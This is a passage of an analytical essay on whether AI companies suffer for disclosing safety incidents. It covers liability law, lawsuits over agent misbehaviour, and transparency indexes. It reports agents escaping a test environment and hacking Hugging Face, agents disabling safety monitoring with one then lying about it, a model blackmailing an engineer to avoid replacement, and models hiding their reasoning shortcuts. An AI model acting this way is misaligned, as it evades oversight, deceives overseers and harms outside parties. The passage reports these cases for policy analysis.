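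Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem, although it appears to in the table above. Juries could still award punitive damages, and larger sums for pain and suffering, against a company that knew of a danger. Victims also have to prove that a particular product harmed them, and often only its maker can produce the evidence. If victims of the untested product in the example could prove their case only half the time, its maker's expected cost would fall from 10 to 5. If testing gave victims the proof they needed, it would then save the company nothing, even without triple damages.

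Ramakrishnan's example of this problem concerns open-weight models. If a criminal uses a closed model to attack a computer network, the developer's logs may show it. If the criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the victims may never be able to prove which model was used. The need for proof therefore favours the riskier kind of release. A court applying negligence might counter this by holding that releasing the weights was unreasonable, but a court applying strict liability would not consider whether the release was reasonable. Ramakrishnan's point is about how a company chooses to release a model, but it also supports the claim that open-weight developers face less legal pressure than closed ones.

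Small companies are protected in another way, because nobody can collect more from a company than it owns. Under the rule of triple damages for known risks, a startup with assets of 50 has an expected cost of 5 if it doesn't test and 2.5 if it does, because any serious accident bankrupts it either way. Tripling the damages therefore doesn't penalise the startup for knowing about the risk, which gives it a reason to test that its richer rival lacks. But the reason is weak, because the startup would pay no more than 2.5 for a test that spares the public an expected harm of 5. Its victims would also go mostly uncompensated.

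Even the largest companies could face damages they can't pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars choosing between two ways of releasing a model. One carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage and the other a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, either amount of damage would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule would give it one, since extra care might persuade a jury that it was not at fault. He also warns that a company facing a ruinous claim may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. His argument suggests that legal trouble could make a careful company less careful, whereas the claim that backlash restrains careful developers assumes that legal trouble slows a company down.

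Gabriel Weil disagrees about the place of liability and would make it the centre of AI policy, because developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. The AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) covers his proposal to let people sue over disasters that were nearly catastrophic. The effect on testing would depend on how courts set the extra damages. If they based them on how close the disaster came to catastrophe, regardless of what the company had known, an untested product would cost the company as much as in the third row of the table, and testing would be worth the money.

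### When testing helps the defence

Several early lawsuits over chatbots accused OpenAI of testing too little, which is not much like Viscusi's scenario. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. According to Ramakrishnan, their complaint accused OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety testing into a week to release a model one day before a Google launch. Several later complaints made similar allegations.

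OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that its published safety scorecard showed the model had passed. It was using in its defence the kind of document that is supposed to expose a company to lawsuits. Ramakrishnan searched for cases in which a developer facing such a suit had said that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. Every developer said it had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer that called the behaviour unpredictable or unpreventable would invite punitive damages, because it would in effect be admitting that it had released something it could not control.

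A company can't count on winning with this argument, and a model that passed its tests is easier to defend than one that failed them. But the argument still matters inside the company, because under negligence law its lawyers can tell executives that better testing may protect them in court.

Ignoring an obvious risk can also be negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts judge companies by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than common practice in their industry. Voluntary standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, can therefore carry legal weight. A developer that skipped its safety tests could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals skip them too.

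This could make a careful company's openness a legal risk for its less careful rivals. Once one developer publishes a test for a danger, plaintiffs can ask why another developer of the same size did not run it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators write this comparison into law by allowing extra damages after a catastrophe if the developer failed to use a precaution that a comparable company was using. He also suggests extra damages for companies that did not look for the harm or did not disclose it. He doubts that these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision.

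Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational harm from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they lose. A well-known company has more of this harm to fear than an obscure one, even if its legal defence is stronger.

### The suit that quotes the companies' own warnings

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair competition, and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. The court had not ruled by early December.

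Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes company leaders extensively and describes the defendants as having been "frank". It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Musk speaking of "summoning the demon". It also cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

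Plaintiffs are using these companies' candour against them, but it is hard to see how silence would help the companies now. Some of the statements are more than ten years old, and nobody can withdraw them. One of the most striking is Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its sale of shares, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires companies to describe their main risks in such filings, so this disclosure was hardly voluntary. The quotations are also mostly about AI in general. They show that the speakers took the danger seriously, but a test report on a particular model would be much stronger evidence of what a company knew when it released that model.

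The nonprofits did not choose whom to sue based on candour, either. Their complaint quotes only a mild remark from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about "safety concerns" and keeping control of superintelligence, yet Meta is a defendant too. Unlike California's suit against OpenAI later the same month, this one covers both the American company with the best safety grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and the one with the worst. The plaintiffs, including Irreplaceable Education Fund, call the five defendants the "Frontier AI Companies", and they have in common that they work at the frontier. An order against them would restrain both Anthropic and SpaceX, but it would not bind a startup that the plaintiffs had not sued.

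## What followed when OpenAI and Anthropic reported their agents' misbehaviour in 2026?

Four days after the nonprofits sued five AI companies, California sued OpenAI alone. The state's case concerns AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic reported other cases of their agents doing things nobody had authorised. Officials then pursued these two companies harder than their rivals. The companies appear to have been penalised for disclosure, though that is true only if officials would have pursued them less had they kept quiet.

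### From the break-in to the lawsuit

OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out days later, when Hugging Face told it.

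METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. Only someone with access to OpenAI's records could have established most of this, because Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not the message board.

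Anthropic searched for similar behaviour by its own models and published reports in July and on 9 October. In the October report, it said Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam.

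By early September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into OpenAI. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting. In the middle of September OpenAI disclosed several more incidents and set itself deadlines for publishing others. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public heard about them only after it. In one case, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September.

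OpenAI also reported in October that agents working inside the company had weakened its safety monitoring. ABC News described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to do so, and one agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

On 30 September, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating both companies. On 14 October the FTC sent them formal demands for documents (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*; CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Such demands help the government gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), an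 unnamed source told Axios that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that the FTC planned to make top executives testify.

State officials concentrated on OpenAI. Fifteen states jointly demanded that the company account for the attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, when at least eight other states were already suing it over harm to users of its chatbot.

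### Where California's allegations come from

Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about its safeguards. He also argues that the way it tests dangerous models is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. In the state's press release on the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office argued that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

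The state could have made most of the main allegations in its lawsuit, at least in outline, without OpenAI's reports of other incidents, though some do depend on what the company chose to publish. This suggests that OpenAI's openness may not have brought on the lawsuit.

| Allegation | Main source | Available without OpenAI's later reports? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of it from the victim | Hugging Face and OpenAI's first announcement | Yes |
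| Agents attacked other outside systems | OpenAI and third parties | In part |
| Agents inside OpenAI suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | OpenAI's report in October | Probably only through a subpoena |
| More capable models are harder to supervise | OpenAI's research report in November | Yes, but not as OpenAI's own finding |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office | Yes |
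| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | OpenAI's earlier assurances, set against its conduct | Yes |
| OpenAI withheld information from investigators | The state's own dealings with OpenAI | Yes |

The allegation of deception depends more on OpenAI's reassurances than on its admissions. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta argues that this was misleading, because the company went on testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. A company that had promised less would be harder to accuse of deception. King and McDonnell explained boycotts in a similar way, through broken expectations.

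OpenAI's warnings about the technology also help the state. Bonta calls the attack foreseeable, and notes that OpenAI had warned about cyberattacks by AI for nearly a decade. He also quotes current and former employees who see a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to a catastrophic loss of control. As in Viscusi's experiment, evidence that a company understood a danger makes its decision to go ahead look worse. Candour does harm OpenAI here, but most of the harm comes from general statements that OpenAI and its staff made long before the incident reports, or from statements the company did not control.

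OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 incidents to the attorney general's office during an investigation, so it does not count as self-disclosure. Bonta then made it public. The figure makes his accusation of secrecy more persuasive, because OpenAI had published only 19 cases a month earlier. But we cannot subtract one number from the other to find how many cases OpenAI had hidden. OpenAI may have published more by November, and the state's count of times that OpenAI "lost control" may not use the same definition as OpenAI's list of misbehaviour.

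A company that isn't under investigation does not have to produce such a figure. Google, Meta and SpaceX may have comparable totals or much lower ones, but no attorney general has published them. An investigation therefore makes a company look worse than its rivals, even if its record is the same.

The penalties California wants do not depend much on how many incidents OpenAI reports. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The two OpenAI defendants are the company and the foundation that controls it. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted misled customers instead, a million of them would bring the total to $5 billion. The larger sum would depend on how many customers OpenAI's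 assurances reached, so admitting to one more incident would add almost nothing to it.

Other parts of the case could harm OpenAI more than the fine. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices, repay money that people and organisations lost, and give up profits from the conduct he considers risky. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could slow its research, which a $400,000 fine would not.

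### California's earlier agreement with OpenAI

California already had unusual power over OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise the assets of charities. So when OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025 to raise money more like an ordinary business, it needed California and Delaware not to object. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions on safety, the use of charitable assets and keeping OpenAI in California.

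*OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, lists some of the terms. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. Within a year, it had to appoint another director who was not on the business's board. It also had to give its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. According to Shopifreaks, the committee has to review the safety and security of each model.

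These terms give the state leverage in at least two ways. Even if no general law requires a company to have a committee that reviews every model, OpenAI signed a binding agreement to have one, so California can enforce it. The long negotiation also gave Bonta's staff detailed knowledge of how OpenAI works, and they have no comparable agreement with the other four companies.

The agreement also gave Bonta political reasons to act. Critics thought he had been too lenient. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked him to revisit the deal, as described in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). They cited evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, which they said showed OpenAI abandoning its charitable mission for profit. Because he had approved the restructuring,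 Bonta would have looked weak if he had ignored a serious safety failure at OpenAI less than a year later.

*OpenAI Report Card* then compared OpenAI's conduct with its obligations. It alleges that the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks, shortly before the attack. It notes that the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as its additional director on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. It calls the appointment a publicity move and complains that nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. But an appointment made under pressure may still improve oversight, and a company that only wanted directors who agreed with it would be unlikely to choose Christiano.

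The lawsuit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that never signed anything with the state. The agreement therefore explains Bonta's close attention to OpenAI better than it explains his accusations. It also suggests a version of the claim that doesn't involve disclosure. OpenAI was easier to regulate because its founders had made it a charity with a public mission, and the state would not have had that opening with a startup founded to make money.

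### Did California single OpenAI out?

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed out that OpenAI had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations its agents had affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing more cases. On this reading, California is punishing the company that has done the most to disclose a shared problem.

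California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little material that anyone could already find, blog posts that served the company's own interests, and a few dozen of its messages to outsiders with parts blacked out. It says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta also disputes that the AI systems unexpectedly went rogue. He says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models, with their usual protections removed, in an environment they could escape from.

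Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can publish a great deal and still tell investigators little beyond that. If OpenAI's public reports left out most of the incidents, the state had good reason to want the rest. OpenAI would still have good reason to feel it is being treated worse than companies that said less, provided its reports were fuller than any rival's.

OpenAI is right that California has so far sued nobody else over such incidents, but it is harder to show that OpenAI was sued because of its openness. Its agents had attacked another company for days, and OpenAI found out only when the victim told it. Neither is true of any incident that Anthropic is known to have reported. Bonta also said in September that he was watching whether the wider AI industry complied with state law.

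The other cases don't follow California's pattern either. The FTC sent demands to Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and the nonprofits sued all five companies, whether or not they had been candid.

The dates also suggest that OpenAI's fuller disclosures did not start its troubles with California. Bonta's investigation was public by early September, before OpenAI announced its further incidents and its deadlines. The October reports on monitoring and the November research came later. They gave the state more material for a case it was already preparing, which hurt OpenAI, but less than provoking a lawsuit would have.

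If OpenAI had handed over every record, Bonta could not have accused it of obstruction, but he might have had better evidence for the state's other accusations. A lawyer who cared only about winning the case might well advise the company to say less. But the same advice would suit any company under investigation, including one that had never published an incident report.

### Could the companies have kept quiet?

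The incident did not trigger California's reporting law for AI developers, so OpenAI's announcement was legally voluntary, but the company had little chance of keeping the attack secret once Hugging Face knew about it. OpenAI could choose only when to speak and how much to say. It could have issued a short notice without the details.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company D in lost business, legal fees and embarrassment. If the company stays silent, there is a probability q that somebody else reveals the incident, in which case it pays a larger cost, E, because it also appears to have covered something up. Silence is cheaper when:

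q × E < D

If exposure would do the company twice as much harm as reporting, the company does better to report whenever the chance of exposure is above 50%. If that chance is only 10%, reporting is better only if exposure would do more than ten times as much harm.

In the Hugging Face case, q was close to 1, so we can learn little from OpenAI's announcement about whether companies suffer for volunteering bad news. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases are more informative, because either incident might have stayed secret if the company had said nothing. The Australian government did not hear from OpenAI about the breach of its portal for about three months, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police looked like any other spam.

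Both companies were criticised once the facts were out. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects of the breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Earlier disclosure might therefore have spared Anthropic some of the criticism, though it would probably have faced none if it had never disclosed the tip.

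Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits cited the false tip to the police in the first paragraph of their complaint against the five companies, along with the Australian breach, an OpenAI agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and a case in which Claude bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The tip was a piece of spam, but it became evidence in a case about the industry's survival, so a company's lawyers might prefer not to report the next such incident.

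This is the episode's best evidence that companies are penalised for disclosure. It concerns minor incidents that outsiders would probably never have noticed. Other companies may be able to learn from such incidents with the least harm, because nobody has yet been seriously hurt. A penalty that applies only to minor incidents would not show up in a study of major scandals.

The chance of exposure also varies between companies. Large laboratories have many employees, some of whom worry publicly about what their employers are building and might reveal a serious incident if the company did not. A small startup whose staff all believe in its product probably faces less risk of a leak. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have reported more than other companies partly because they were less confident of keeping incidents secret. If so, their reports are poor evidence that they are more honest, but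 the two companies still bear any penalty that follows.

### Anthropic, and the companies that reported less

Anthropic is the most useful comparison for OpenAI because it also reported misbehaviour but had no victim like Hugging Face. It faced milder consequences. By early December it had received the FTC's demand and was a defendant in the nonprofits' suit, but California had not sued it, and the 15 states had addressed their demand to OpenAI.

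| Company | What became public about its models from July to November 2026 | Official and legal response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face and 19 published cases by mid-October | California's investigation and suit, the demand from 15 states, the FTC's demand, the nonprofits' suit |
| Anthropic | Unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip to the police | The FTC's demand, the nonprofits' suit |
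| Google | A training error that led a model to hide more of its shortcuts | The nonprofits' suit |
| Meta | None of the four further incidents in the opening of the nonprofits' complaint | The nonprofits' suit |
| SpaceX's AI division | None of the four further incidents in the opening of the nonprofits' complaint | The nonprofits' suit |

The commercial damage to Anthropic is hard to detect. The company filed amended share-sale documents on 10 November, a month after its October report, so it had evidently not abandoned the sale. Fortune reported that its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 47% more than in the second quarter. Growth had been 144% the quarter before, but the third quarter ended before the October report came out. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat in October and November, according to The Wall Street Journal. Customers may have left because of the incidents,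 but competition could have had the same effect, and it is impossible to tell which from these figures.

In October, Google did publish an awkward finding of its own. During a training run, it had accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then discussed fewer shortcuts openly, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. No official is known to have acted on this. The problem had occurred inside a laboratory and harmed nobody outside Google.

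OpenAI's October report on monitoring also described a problem inside the company, and California used it in a lawsuit. The most obvious difference between the two cases is that OpenAI was already under investigation when it published. A company that regulators are leaving alone may be able to admit such a fault with little harm to itself, while one already facing a case gives its opponents something to quote. If so, disclosure adds to existing pressure more often than it creates new pressure. But two reports are far too few to settle this, and their findings differed in content as well as timing.

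The FTC's choice of companies is better evidence for the claim. Google is at least as well known as Anthropic, so fame alone does not explain why the reported demands went to Anthropic and not to Google. Anthropic had published a report in July, and Axios connected the investigation to scrutiny of previously undisclosed incidents. Anthropic's October report cannot have started the investigation, which was public nine days earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, the FTC has told CBS News that it is looking at "other AI companies", so Google, Meta or SpaceX may still receive demands.

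The comparison lacks an equally risky company that stayed silent. Meta and SpaceX may have had no serious incidents, had some but not looked for them, or found some and decided not to disclose them. Anthropic found many of its cases because it looked for them. A company that doesn't search has less to report and can truthfully say that it knows of no problem. The apparent penalty for disclosure would then also be a penalty for searching, much like the one Ramakrishnan fears from the law of damages.

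The nonprofits say several companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of possible attacks and losses of control. If many of those turn out to be real, and some belong to companies that have reported little, outsiders will be better able to compare how open and quiet companies are treated. The most informative case would be one in which a victim caught a quiet company's agents, as Hugging Face caught OpenAI's. If officials treated that company more harshly than OpenAI, staying quiet would look unwise. If they treated it the same or more gently, OpenAI would have reason to doubt that publishing its 19 cases had helped it.

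## Do criticised companies disclose less and promise less?

Backlash could make the leading AI companies less careful even if it doesn't change which companies lead. A company that suffers for publishing bad news may publish less of it, and one that suffers for breaking a promise may make fewer promises. Rivals who see this may do the same. AI companies became more secretive about some things in 2025, and by mid-2026 most of the leading American ones had weakened their safety pledges. But competition, cost and trade secrets explain most of these changes better than fear of criticism does.

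### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and learned from company emails that it was about to be replaced by a newer system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer kept it running. It did so in 84% of runs in one version, where the replacement was more capable and shared Claude's values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. In another test, Claude reported its users to the authorities for what it considered unethical behaviour.

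*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the headlines were about scheming, blackmail and deceit. People on social media attacked Anthropic over the model's readiness to inform on its users, and some said the results would make users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman praised Anthropic's openness, but thought other companies would probably disclose less to avoid the same treatment. But before the launch, an Anthropic product manager had told her that the company wanted to pressure all the laboratories to improve safety.

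Goldman's examples of secretive rivals don't support her prediction, because both came before the reaction to Claude. Google had published its late, thin report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

Anthropic also kept disclosing. A month later it published similar tests of 16 models from several developers, and in one version models from Google, OpenAI and xAI also resorted to blackmail in most runs. Unlike the incidents of 2026, this case allows a comparison with several equally risky companies that had stayed silent. Their models behaved about as badly in the same test, yet Claude had attracted most of the alarming headlines because Anthropic had looked for the problem first and reported it. Anthropic was therefore penalised for disclosing, but apparently only slightly, since theirritation was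 mainly embarrassment and its business kept growing.

LeiTech, a Chinese technology outlet, doubts that there was any penalty. It argues that alarming safety reports are marketing, because the public assumes a dangerous model is a powerful one. It compares the reports to the benchmark scores phone makers show off at launches, and points out that companies tend to publish them on the day they release a product.

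The timing is weak evidence, because a system card is supposed to come out with its model. LeiTech is also wrong that nobody objected to the Claude report. Still, a company can annoy its users and impress its investors with the same document, so the two accounts are compatible. But if frightening results were simply good advertising, we would expect most companies to publish them, and most do not.

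### Are companies disclosing less?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, is the best record of what AI companies disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. The questions cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself (including its risks), and what happens after its release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer independently, and every company could contest its results.

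These are the scores of the six companies that have appeared in all three editions.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Meta and OpenAI led this group in 2023 and came last in 2025. The overall average fell by 17 points in a year, but that exaggerates the change. The researchers had rewritten the test, and 55 of the 100 questions were new while only nine were unchanged. They had also added four companies, including xAI, and all four scored badly. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025.

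Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 14 of them submitted reports, often with information they had never published before. In 2025, the researchers approached 23 companies and only seven submitted reports. Anthropic was among those that stopped. One company that refused said its team was too busy, and another thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses.

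Some companies did become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model that year. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more than average about risks, the subject that fear of a safety backlash should have made them most reluctant to discuss. Each earned 60% of the available points for disclosing risks, against an average of 32%, and 80% for disclosing what they do about those risks, against an average of 37%. But both earned no points for disclosing computing power, and each scored at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model.

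Wan and colleagues suggest that companies hide their use of computing power because it gives them a competitive edge, and hide their training data because of copyright lawsuits. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit, over pirated books, for $1.5 billion. Backlash through lawsuits has therefore probably made AI companies more secretive about where they got their data, but not about how dangerous their models are.

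The index also gives some support to the idea that reporting risks can hurt a company. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from capability tests. Only four (Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. The researchers think that capability results help to sell a product, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. This is hard to reconcile with LeiTech's theory that danger helps to sell AI.

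Some little-known companies disclosed more than the claim might lead us to expect. IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, followed by Writer, an American startup, with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Few people outside the industry have heard of the last two. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying. Midjourney, a small company that makes an image generator for consumers, scored only 14, the same as xAI.

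However, none of the top three companies competes at the frontier. IBM put the cost of one of its models at about $10 million, so it gives away less by explaining how it made the model than a frontier developer would. The index also left out companies that had not released a model in 2025. That excludes any startup working towards a frontier model in private, which is the kind of company that people who make the claim worry about.

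Fame may even encourage some kinds of disclosure. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept promises they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, against an average of 53%. The top six were all large, well-known developers, including Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so the scores reflect how well companies documented their conduct as much as the conduct itself. Still, we would not expect the best-known companies to score highest if fame mainly led companies to disclose less.

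### Why did companies weaken their pledges?

Companies can promise less while disclosing just as much. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. In 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and 11 others later adopted similar ones. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause. But a footnote let it relax them if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards.

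On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept its existing safeguards but turned some stricter future ones, such as protecting its models from theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the company had only a weak case for asking others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

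These reasons concern competition and cost. Anthropic's complaint about politics was that governments had put too little pressure on the industry as a whole, which suggests that backlash was not the cause. In Carlsmith's terms, it had promised individual restraint in the hope of collective restraint, which did not follow. A company will prefer this explanation to a less flattering one, but OpenAI had moved in the same direction earlier, saying in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

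Holden Karnofsky led Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Writing in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says criticism played a part in the revision, though it came largely from people who care about AI safety. He had always expected to revise the policy, and was frustrated that many people treated any loosening of it as dishonourable. He says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had known this would happen, and he thinks this attitude makes people afraid to admit mistakes.

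Karnofsky's statement is the clearest from inside a laboratory that fear of criticism can lead a company to promise less. It fits King and McDonnell's idea that broken expectations attract boycotts. But he is describing what he would have done in 2023, and he says the revision itself was mainly meant to correct design flaws.

The critics also had a point. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of abandoning a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund broadly accept the company's reasons, but say it had let people believe that the pledge was firmer than it was. Public anger over broken pledges discourages companies from making them, but it also gives companies a reason to keep the ones they make, and pledges would be worth very little without it.

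Karnofsky also describes a penalty that Anthropic had created for itself. Its policy would have required it to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements. Juries gave Viscusi's car makers a similar reason not to study their risks. Removing the automatic pause may therefore have made Anthropic's risk assessments more honest, while weakening its response when they find that a model has crossed a threshold.

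Anthropic offered more disclosure in exchange for the weaker promise. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which gives an overall judgement of how dangerous its models are and can cover models it uses only internally. An independent reviewer has to check these reports only in limited circumstances. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Williams and Freund welcome the additions but fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the reports.

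Anthropic made further changes despite the reaction. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July, though some may have been minor.

### Who controls what outside evaluators publish?

After the attack on Hugging Face, the leading companies promised to let outsiders examine them more closely. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI said evaluators should have editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had privately sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

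The companies were worried that evaluators working inside one laboratory might take its trade secrets to another, these people said. The two sides were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. These precautions make sense if a company fears its competitors, but would do little to protect it from embarrassment.

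However, the details that reveal a company's methods may also reveal how dangerous its model is. Another person told Reuters that this overlap had led to arguments and redactions. A company could therefore hide bad news by calling it a trade secret, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it really was one.

Of all the changes in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's edits to a report on the Hugging Face attack look most like a response to backlash. The edits removed confidential information but also affected the report's structure, tone and emphasis, according to a Russian-language summary of the Reuters story. Trade secrets are a harder explanation to apply here, because removing a secret seldom requires changing the tone. OpenAI was by then facing investigations and lawsuits, and a milder report would have been useful to it. The researchers said that their main conclusions had survived the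 edits.

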